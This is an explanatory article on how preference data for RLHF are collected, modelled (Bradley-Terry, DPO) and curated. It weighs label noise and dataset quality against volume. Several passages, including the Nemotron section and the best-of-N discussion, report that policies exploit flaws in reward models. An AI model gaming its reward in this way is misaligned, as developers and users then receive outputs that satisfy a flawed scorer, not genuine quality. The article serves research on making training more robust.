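# Collecting and curating preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback

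## What preference data are and where they enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of its answers is better. These judgements and the answers they compare are called *preference data*. Developers use them to teach qualities that nobody has expressed as a formula, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone.

The basic unit of preference data is the *preference pair*, which consists of one prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response someone judged better. The response judged better is the *chosen response*, and the other is the *rejected response*. An *annotator* is a person who labels responses. A *specialist annotator* has training or work experience in the subject, such as a nurse who judges medical answers. Annotators follow *guidelines*, which are written instructions for judging responses.

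### The stages of training

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. That makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions well. Developers improve its answers in later training stages, together known as post-training. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT.

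The first stage after pretraining is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate *instruction data*, meaning prompts paired with example answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. Imitation improves a model considerably, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as picking the other of two synonyms. The objective also trains the model to reproduce the weak answers in the dataset along with the strong ones.

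To collect preferences, the team next samples several responses to each prompt, usually from the fine-tuned model, and asks annotators which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 training prompts at this stage and had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields from six pairs for four responses to 36 for nine. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, so preference pairs whose responses come from that model or a closely related one are called *on-policy data*.

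The pairs then train a *reward model*, which gives any response a score that stands in for human judgement. It is typically a language model whose final layer has been changed to output a single number. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this stage, none of them with human labels. Nobody reads the responses during training, so the policy learns mistakes that the reward model picked up from its pairs. A team can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process. A team can also use a reward model without further training of the policy, through *best-of-N*, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest.

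### One record

Here is a complete preference pair, with invented text.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a two-sentence message to my landlord. The boiler broke on Monday and I want it repaired this week. |
| Response A | Hi, the boiler has been out since Monday and we have no hot water. Could you send someone to repair it by Friday? |
| Response B | Dear Sir or Madam, I hope this message finds you well. I am writing about the boiler at the property. It appears to have stopped working. I would appreciate your attention to this matter at your earliest convenience. |
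| Label | A is better |

Response A is the chosen response and response B is the rejected one. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* specifies the same layout for customers tuning a model on their own data: a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred.

Another annotator might have picked B for its politeness. If the guidelines put the user's explicit instructions first, that label would be *label noise*, meaning that it differs from the label careful judgement under the guidelines would give. Teams watch for noise partly by measuring *agreement*, which is how often annotators give the same label. They often correct this figure for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, before any correction for chance. A method that learns from such labels has to treat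 each one as fallible evidence about quality.

### From labels to scores

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a reward model scores the first landlord message 1.8 and the second 0.7. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1.1}) \approx 0.75$, so the model predicts that three in four annotators would choose A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with a lead of about 190 points giving an expected score of 75%.

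A reward model's preference predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same, so a score of 1.8 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

Training looks for scores under which the labels that annotators actually gave are as probable as possible. For one pair, that means minimising the loss

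$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

and the full loss is the average over the dataset. In the landlord case the loss is $-\ln 0.75$, about 0.29. Had the annotator picked B, the same scores would give a loss of about 1.39. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard the pair pulls on the scores, would be 0.75 instead of 0.25. A single reversed label on this pair therefore pulls three times as hard as a correct one, in the wrong direction.

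The formula also assumes that people's mistakes vanish as the gap in quality grows. At a difference of 5, it gives a 99.3% probability that a person will choose the better response. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps every predicted probability at 95%.

Reinforcement learning then maximises the score, usually minus a penalty. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, Stiennon and colleagues used

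$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the response, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same quantity for the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the supervised model loses 0.23 points. The penalty (the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are) discourages the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer. It also keeps responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in its training pairs, because outside that range its scores are guesswork.

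*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective above and showed that its best policy fixes the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when Bradley-Terry takes a difference, which leaves a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

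$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_c) - g(y_r)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the supervised model. The quantity $g(y)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the largest updates come from pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The method needs the same records as training a reward model.

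### Why people compare answers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which can be hard to write by hand. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows what function that is. A rough substitute tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the substitute but not the person. The landlord message has the same problem. A program could count sentences and search for the word "Monday", but a policy trained against that program would have no reason to produce anything except two short sentences with "Monday" in them. Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries optimised for the reward model to be better than summaries optimised for ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference text.

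Preference data can be collected for some tasks that people cannot demonstrate, because they can still recognise good performance. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to provide than absolute scores, and just as useful for learning.

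The label "chosen" means that a response is better than the alternative shown, not that it is correct. Response A in the record above invents a detail, since the tenant never mentioned hot water, but it deserves the label because B breaks the two-sentence limit and omits the deadline. Lambert notes that all the responses to a prompt can be wrong, or all of them right, and a model can still learn from careful labels on them. If both responses in a pair are bad, however, the model cannot learn that from the label. The labels also don't represent the judgement of humanity at large. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

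### A short history

Researchers had experimented with learning from human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the approach to deep neural networks. Their annotators watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. Most of the tasks took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward.

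A 2019 project at OpenAI produced summaries that its annotators rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their annotators, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback on their performance. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with these comparisons, to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone. Some of this advantage came from the models learning to write longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced the preference for them by about five percentage points.

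InstructGPT extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. On the team's own test prompts, annotators preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

### Where human judgement remains in 2025 and 2026

Much of the reinforcement learning in current models uses no preference data. A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), such rewards are now the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, lists several advantages of using a program to assign rewards, including that it gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and has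 fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned reward. The guide recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be verified this way.

Recent technical reports show that division of labour. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained a set of specialised teacher models and then trained one student model to match them. The software-engineering teacher was rewarded for passing hidden tests. The chat teacher went through repeated rounds of RLHF, and after each round the developers used internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses and curated data to address them. They also mixed RLHF data into training for the instruction-following and factuality teacher, to preserve helpfulness and alignment with human preferences. NVIDIA observed that policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model as they grow more capable,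 and responded by using a larger reward model and training it on more data.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the separate effects of rewards learned from preferences and rewards based on automatic checks. They trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, of which about 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's open collections of human-annotated comparisons. They kept mathematics and competitive programming out of the RLHF stage because automatic checks are more reliable there; including mathematics prompts had lowered the score on a competition-mathematics benchmark by 2%. For one 8-billion-parameter model, RLHF raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, from 71.7 to 89.9. It also raised a coding score from 56.7 to 67.3, although it used no coding prompts, apparently by making the model less wordy and repetitive. But the score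 on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys exact formatting instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. When the team rewarded only obedience to such instructions, chat quality dropped, because a bad summary can meet a 300-word limit as easily as a good one.

Developers increasingly use both verified correctness and preference data as reward signals. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes separate reward systems for verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. The system for non-verifiable tasks is built on curated preference pairs and scores research reports against a *rubric* (a list of criteria written for one prompt or task). In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) rank responses by verified correctness first and use a preference-based score only to break ties.

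The companies behind the leading closed models confirm that they still use human preferences, but give few details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material, and Google (2026) repeated this in a training-data summary in July. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, mentions paid workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data for these models comes from people. The rest is *AI feedback*, which consists of labels or scores that a language model gives in place of a person.

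The name RLHF does not indicate how much of the feedback comes from humans. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a stage called RLHF, but the developers collected no new human labels for it. They took prompts from an existing public dataset, ignored its preference labels during training, and used an openly available reward model to produce every score.

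## Why quality can matter more than volume

A team with a fixed budget can buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones. The better choice depends on the kind of mistakes in the quick labels. Random mistakes act like missing data, and a larger dataset makes up for them at a cost that is easy to calculate. Collecting more data does not remove mistakes that most annotators make in the same direction, or pairs that have little to do with the task.

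### The price of random slips

Suppose that careful judgement would favour response A over response B with probability $p$, and that slips of attention reverse each label with probability $e$, whatever the pair. An annotator then records A either by favouring A and labelling correctly, or by favouring B and slipping:

$$P(\text{label is A}) = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

Subtracting one half leaves $(1-2e)(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so slips multiply the lean towards the better response by $1-2e$. For the landlord messages, $p$ was 0.75, a lean of 25 percentage points. At a flip rate of 25%, annotators choose A 62.5% of the time, and the lean falls to 12.5 points.

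Among $n$ labels, the share going to A has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so a lean half as large takes four times as many labels to detect equally well. The number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$. The table gives the number at which the lean in the landlord example reaches two standard errors.

| Flip rate | Share of labels for A | Labels needed | Multiple of the clean figure |
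|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 16 | 1 |
| 10% | 70% | 25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 65% | 44 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 64 | 4 |
| 30% | 60% | 100 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 55% | 400 | 25 |

Real pairs rarely get more than a few labels each, but a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, and the arithmetic applies to the pool. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a matching result for training a policy. They corrected the DPO loss for a known flip rate and showed that the policy's error is at most of the order of

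$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the policy and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping this bound fixed as $e$ rises means multiplying $n$ by $1/(1-2e)^2$. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, and because it gives an upper limit on the error, real training may need fewer labels. Without the correction, random flips also compress the scores. At a flip rate of 25%, annotators never appear to favour a response more than 75% of the time, so a standard reward model learns a gap of at most about 1.1 between two responses, however far apart they are. It can still learn the right order.

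A label with a 10% flip rate is worth about 2.6 labels with a 25% flip rate (64 divided by 25), so a team can justify paying up to 2.6 times as much for it, or somewhat more if prompts and responses are expensive to produce.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the same multiple. Where one response is definitely better, two annotators who err independently agree with probability $a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, so $(1-2e)^2 = 2a - 1$. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would mean a flip rate of about 16% and a need for 2.2 times as many labels. When both labels are equally common, $2a-1$ is also Cohen's kappa, so the multiple is one divided by kappa. This calculation counts differences of taste as errors and misses mistakes that both annotators make.

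If three annotators are each wrong 25% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong 15.6% of the time. Compared with using single labels, a team that takes majority votes needs about half as many pairs but three times as many labels for each, so it needs more labels overall. If random mistakes were the only problem, the team would do better to label new pairs instead. Repeated labels are worth paying for mainly because they expose careless annotators, unclear guidelines and pairs that nobody can judge reliably.

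### Experiments with noisy labels

The harm from label noise grows steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%, and Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found the same pattern in trained policies. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, had it label pairs of responses from a smaller model, and corrupted a chosen share of the labels before training the smaller model with DPO. They then measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. Below 30% noise, each extra ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the drop was 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. Spreading the errors evenly or concentrating them on close calls made no significant difference.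 The trained model had only 770 million parameters, so the exact thresholds may not hold for current models.

Tolerance of noise also depends on how distinct the preferences are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed a simplified setting in which examples fall into two clusters with opposite preferred answers. Given enough data, the model's error on new examples stays near zero for flip rates up to

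$$\frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster holds together. More data pushes the tolerable flip rate towards one half, and looser clusters pull it down. Reducing $\gamma$ from 2 to 0.2 makes the subtracted term 5.5 times larger, and offsetting that takes more than 30 times as much data. Im and Li's experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the theory, but they used short statements about personality and goals, which are much simpler than open-ended answers. If the result carries over, noise does more damage as a team moves from obvious contrasts to subtle ones, which it has to do as its model improves.

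*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that reward models tolerate noisy labels. An 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on HelpSteer2 after 25% of the labels were replaced with random ones, and its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804. With 50% random labels, it was 0.757. On a second benchmark, 25% random labels made no difference. A random label often favors the right response by chance. The labels had seven levels, from "much worse" to "much better", so replacing a quarter of them reversed the direction of only about 11% of all labels and turned another 4% into ties. Most of the loss in accuracy was in the harder categories, with reasoning falling from 0.804 to 0.722 while safety barely changed.

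### Mistakes that more data cannot remove

Suppose instead that annotators share a habit of favouring the longer response, and that in the landlord example this adds 1.5 points to response B's score. The true gap of 1.1 in favour of A becomes a gap of 0.4 in favour of B, and annotators now choose A with probability $\sigma(-0.4)$, about 40%. With 100 labels, the share for A is 40% give or take ten percentage points, and the team might still suspect a tie. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to one percentage point, so the extra data makes the team more confident in the wrong conclusion that B is better.

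Part of the error in a learned preference comes from sampling and random slips, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. The rest comes from habits that annotators share, and more labels don't reduce it. Agreement statistics don't reveal this second part, since annotators with the same habit agree more often. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses, for example, a reward model can separate length from quality only with help from outside those labels, such as better guidelines or a check by other judges.

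Afsharrad and colleagues also found that what they call systematic noise did almost no harm, even when it affected every label. But they moved each label one level up or down with equal probability, and such errors largely cancel out. The result therefore doesn't show that a habit of shifting all labels in the same direction would be harmless.

### How noisy the public datasets are

Published estimates of noise in preference data are high, but they measure different things. Gao and colleagues collected figures from earlier work and put the usual range at 20% to 40%. The figures run from 19% to 37% for crowd workers judging chatbot conversations, and from 15% to more than 41% for AI feedback.

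Some estimates come from looking for labels that contradict a trained model. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then counting the pairs it still ranks the other way. The model's rankings contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 20% in the Reddit summary dataset. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five datasets.

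| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Share flagged by Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody rechecked the flagged labels, and the 48% figure for SHP, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes, cannot be a rate of random flips. If 48% of the labels were randomly flipped, no reward model could match more than about 52% of new labels, yet Gao and colleagues list one that matched 74%. Pan and colleagues treated each response as a separate item with its own label, which may partly explain why the figure is so high. A good response can still lose to a better one, and a program that evaluates it alone may wrongly flag its label as an error.

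Training results give some support to the 25% figure for HH-RLHF. Reversing the disputed labels before DPO produced better policies on balance, and *RLTHF* takes this to mean that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. If so, at least one label in eight was wrong. A team can estimate the noise rate in its own data by having experts or a stronger model re-label a random 5%, as *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of pairs re-labeled rather than the size of the dataset, and 400 pairs are enough to estimate a noise rate of 25% to within about four percentage points.

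### Ten thousand pairs against 161,000

HelpSteer2, which contains 10,681 pairs, is the best-known case for small, careful datasets. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model on this dataset and separately on three older ones. The first, HH-RLHF, has about 161,000 training pairs. The second, Open Assistant, is a crowdsourced collection of conversations, of which the team used 56,000 in another experiment. The third, NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer dataset, has tens of thousands of rated responses. The team then used RewardBench to test how often each reward model scored the better of two responses higher.

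| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on the older datasets score no higher than 60% in the Chat-Hard category, while the one trained on HelpSteer2 scores above 80%. This category tests whether a reward model can tell a good response from a great one. In the ordinary Chat category, where one response is plainly bad, models trained on the older datasets did as well or better. HelpSteer2 also brought no advantage on a group of older test sets, possibly because some of the competing models had trained on data from the same sources as those tests.

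Random noise may not be enough to explain the result. If 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were flipped, its 161,000 pairs would be about as useful as 40,000 clean ones, still almost four times as many as HelpSteer2 has. If 39% were flipped, they would be only as useful as about 7,800 clean pairs. The 25% rate is more plausible, which suggests that the datasets differ in something besides the rate of random labeling errors.

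HelpSteer2 differs from the other datasets in several ways. Stronger models wrote its responses, so its pairs are closer to the contrasts that RewardBench's Chat-Hard category tests. Its responses are on average three times as long as HelpSteer's, and annotators gave them a mean coherence rating of 3.64 out of 4. The team also tuned the learning rate on HelpSteer2 and appears to have reused the settings for the other datasets, which may have put those datasets at a disadvantage.

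The training target may also have contributed. The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 learned to predict ratings from 0 to 4 for five qualities, including verbosity, and its developers credit this with part of the gain. Follow-up work by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggests that this part is small. They collected ratings and preferences for the same responses, and a model trained on the five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The difference on Chat-Hard was larger, 85.5 against 80.3, but still much smaller than the gap of 20 points or more between HelpSteer2 and the older datasets.

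HelpSteer2 also took more work than its size suggests. At least three people rated every response, and the team and its vendor threw out about half of all the ratings. Three remaining ratings for each of 21,362 responses implies roughly 128,000 ratings before the cut, not far below the number of pairs in HH-RLHF. The comparison supports spending effort on strong responses, repeated judgement and strict selection, but it doesn't show that 10,000 quick labels would give the same result.

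### What more comparisons buy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much additional comparisons help. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human judge to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Smaller reward models trained on these labels then chose responses by best-of-N, and the large model scored the chosen responses. The best score each small model could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

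The curve is very flat. By this formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons has arrived by about 10,000. This helps explain why reward models tolerate random noise so well in experiments. If 25% of labels are flipped, 300,000 labels are only as informative as 75,000 clean ones, but on this curve that loses only about a fifth of the improvement. The same trend held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The conclusion is limited because the labels came from a model and because the dataset grew by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest version covered only two prompts. Some of the early gain must come from seeing more kinds of prompt.

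Averages can hide large differences between kinds of judgement. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, taking the answer with more net votes as the chosen response. They sorted their tests into three groups:

- **Adversarial tests**, in which one response is well written but wrong, incomplete or off the topic. Models of every size kept improving as the data grew.
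- **Objective tests**, in which one response is correct and the other is not. The 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest model did not improve on any.
- **Subjective tests**, in which the label records what a person or a language model preferred. Performance levelled off early or declined at every size.

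Style accounts for part of the failure on subjective tests. Early in training, the models ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. More data raised the second figure without lowering the first. The models were learning not to rely on length, but the crowd workers and GPT-4 who labeled the subjective tests often preferred longer responses. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more training data still did not improve results. Wang and colleagues leave this unexplained, but suspect that the preferences of StackExchange voters conflict with those in the tests. If they are right, a team that wants a particular tone cannot expect to get it by training on millions of other people's votes.

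The source of the data mattered even when the amount was the same. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, compared with 77.0 for the same number from Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3, although RewardBench covers much more than mathematics. So data from a narrow field can transfer well, at least to tests of correctness and general quality.

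WorldPM also compares three existing datasets, using each to fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model without the StackExchange training. The datasets are HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs, labelled by GPT-4) and a collection by the RLHFlow project (800,000 pairs).

| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 | UltraFeedback, 100,000 | RLHFlow, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences of chatbot users | 64.8 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
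| Good against great responses (Chat-Hard) | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 | 73.7 | 87.8 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 | 69.6 | 60.5 |
| ArenaHard, best of 64 responses | 88.5 | 89.2 | 90.4 |

The datasets differ in content as well as size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of volume. Still, the largest dataset clearly improved mathematics, slightly improved chat quality and reduced harmlessness. The smallest dataset matched it on Chat-Hard with less than a hundredth as many pairs.

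A large, rough dataset can teach a reward model to recognise correctness, and a small, careful one can then teach it the team's standard. Training on the 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 gave a score of 69.3 on a coding test when the model had already been trained on StackExchange, compared with 60.8 when it had not. The same initial training added only 1.3 points for the 800,000-pair collection. Developers of open reward models now also combine scale with selection. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, reports keeping 26 million of 40 million collected pairs.

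### Lessons from other training data

The belief that a little good data is enough comes largely from work on instruction data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers' explanation was that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

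Later work narrowed that claim. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of fine-tuning examples was enough to teach the style of an answer, but performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning kept rising as examples were added. Small sets can still work for reasoning if the base model is strong and the examples are well selected. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 worked solutions from a pool of 59,000. They found that training on the whole pool added little, while training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave clearly worse results.

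In the HelpSteer2 project, Wang, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on two sets of general chat data. The model scored 6.75 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, after training on 56,000 Open Assistant conversations, and 7.96 after training on 100,000 conversations written mostly by strong language models. The second set was both larger and better, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and quality, but the researchers attribute the first set's weaker result to its uneven answers.

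Filtering, choosing the mixture, and removing duplicates are useful for preference data as well as for pretraining and instruction data. The HelpSteer2 team removed non-English prompts and prompts with code because its annotators could not judge them. It also grouped its prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly from them, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. Removing duplicates from preference data has to take account of pairs that share a prompt. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling all the pairs together made its reward model overfit, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. A dataset with 36 pairs for each prompt therefore holds much less information than the number of pairs suggests.

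A good document is useful by itself, but the value of a response in a preference pair depends on the response it is compared with. If both responses are excellent and equally good, a reward model learns nothing about which to prefer. When Wang, Dong and colleagues converted HelpSteer2 into pairs for DPO, they had to drop every pair with tied helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 of about 10,100 pairs. Filters that score each response separately can miss this problem, or make it worse by removing the weak responses that provided the contrast.

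Unlike an encyclopedia article, preference data also becomes less useful for training as models improve. In HelpSteer, annotators' ratings of coherence and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.63. In HelpSteer2, where nearly all the responses were coherent, that correlation fell to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. A reward model trained on the older data would have learned to distinguish coherent responses from incoherent ones, which is rarely useful for judging newer models' responses.

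Preference data differs from examples for imitation mainly in how the trained model is used. A model that learns by imitation reproduces a rare fault about as often as it appears in its examples, but optimizing a policy against a reward model favors whatever scores highest, including faults. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model mistakenly scores above everything else. Users would see that flaw 0.1% of the time with ordinary sampling. With best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, they would see it about 10% of the time with 100 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000. Collecting more comparisons makes the reward model harder to exploit, but only slowly. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the distance that a policy can usefully move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of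 comparisons, so doubling that distance requires roughly the square of the original number.

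## Defining the task, the prompts and the guidelines

Preference data are *task-specific* when they match the intended use in five respects: the subject, the kind of request, the language, the users, and the standard of a good answer. Exam questions on employment law, for example, cover some of the same subject matter as an assistant that helps small firms run their payroll. But students and office managers ask for different things, and an examiner judges answers by a different standard from someone running a payroll. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) similarly defines a "preference domain" as a source of data with its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and accidental regularities.

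Once a team has settled these five points, it samples real requests and balances them by topic and difficulty. It then writes guidelines, tries them on a small batch, and revises them.

### What a mismatch teaches

General preference data may help surprisingly little in a specialised subject. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. One of the best general reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork project, picked the better answer 78.1% of the time. Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built on, scored 75.7% when simply prompted to judge, so training on a very large general collection had added 2.4 points.

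Training on legal data did not reliably fix this. Huang and colleagues built 39,000 legal pairs, using GPT-5.2 to score the responses against reference answers, and trained ordinary reward models on them. Accuracy fell to 73.0% when they started from Qwen3-8B, but rose from 65.8% to 72.6% when they started from an older, weaker model. About 33,000 of the pairs came from judicial exam material, while the benchmark also covers tasks such as extracting a timeline from a case file and drafting an indictment. The Qwen3 reward model improved slightly on recalling legal rules but got worse at judging extraction, analysis and drafting. This pattern is consistent with a mismatch between the kinds of request in the training data and the benchmark, although the researchers did not test this explanation. Showing Qwen3-8B a reference answer, without further training, raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

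Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, changed the form of the task more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO on human comparisons, and then had it summarise news articles. A language model judge rated its summaries above the human-written references 85% of the time on Reddit and 38% on news. News was already harder for the untrained model, which scored 45% on Reddit and 16% on news. When the researchers mixed news summaries into the supervised stage and kept the same Reddit preferences, the news score rose to 69%.

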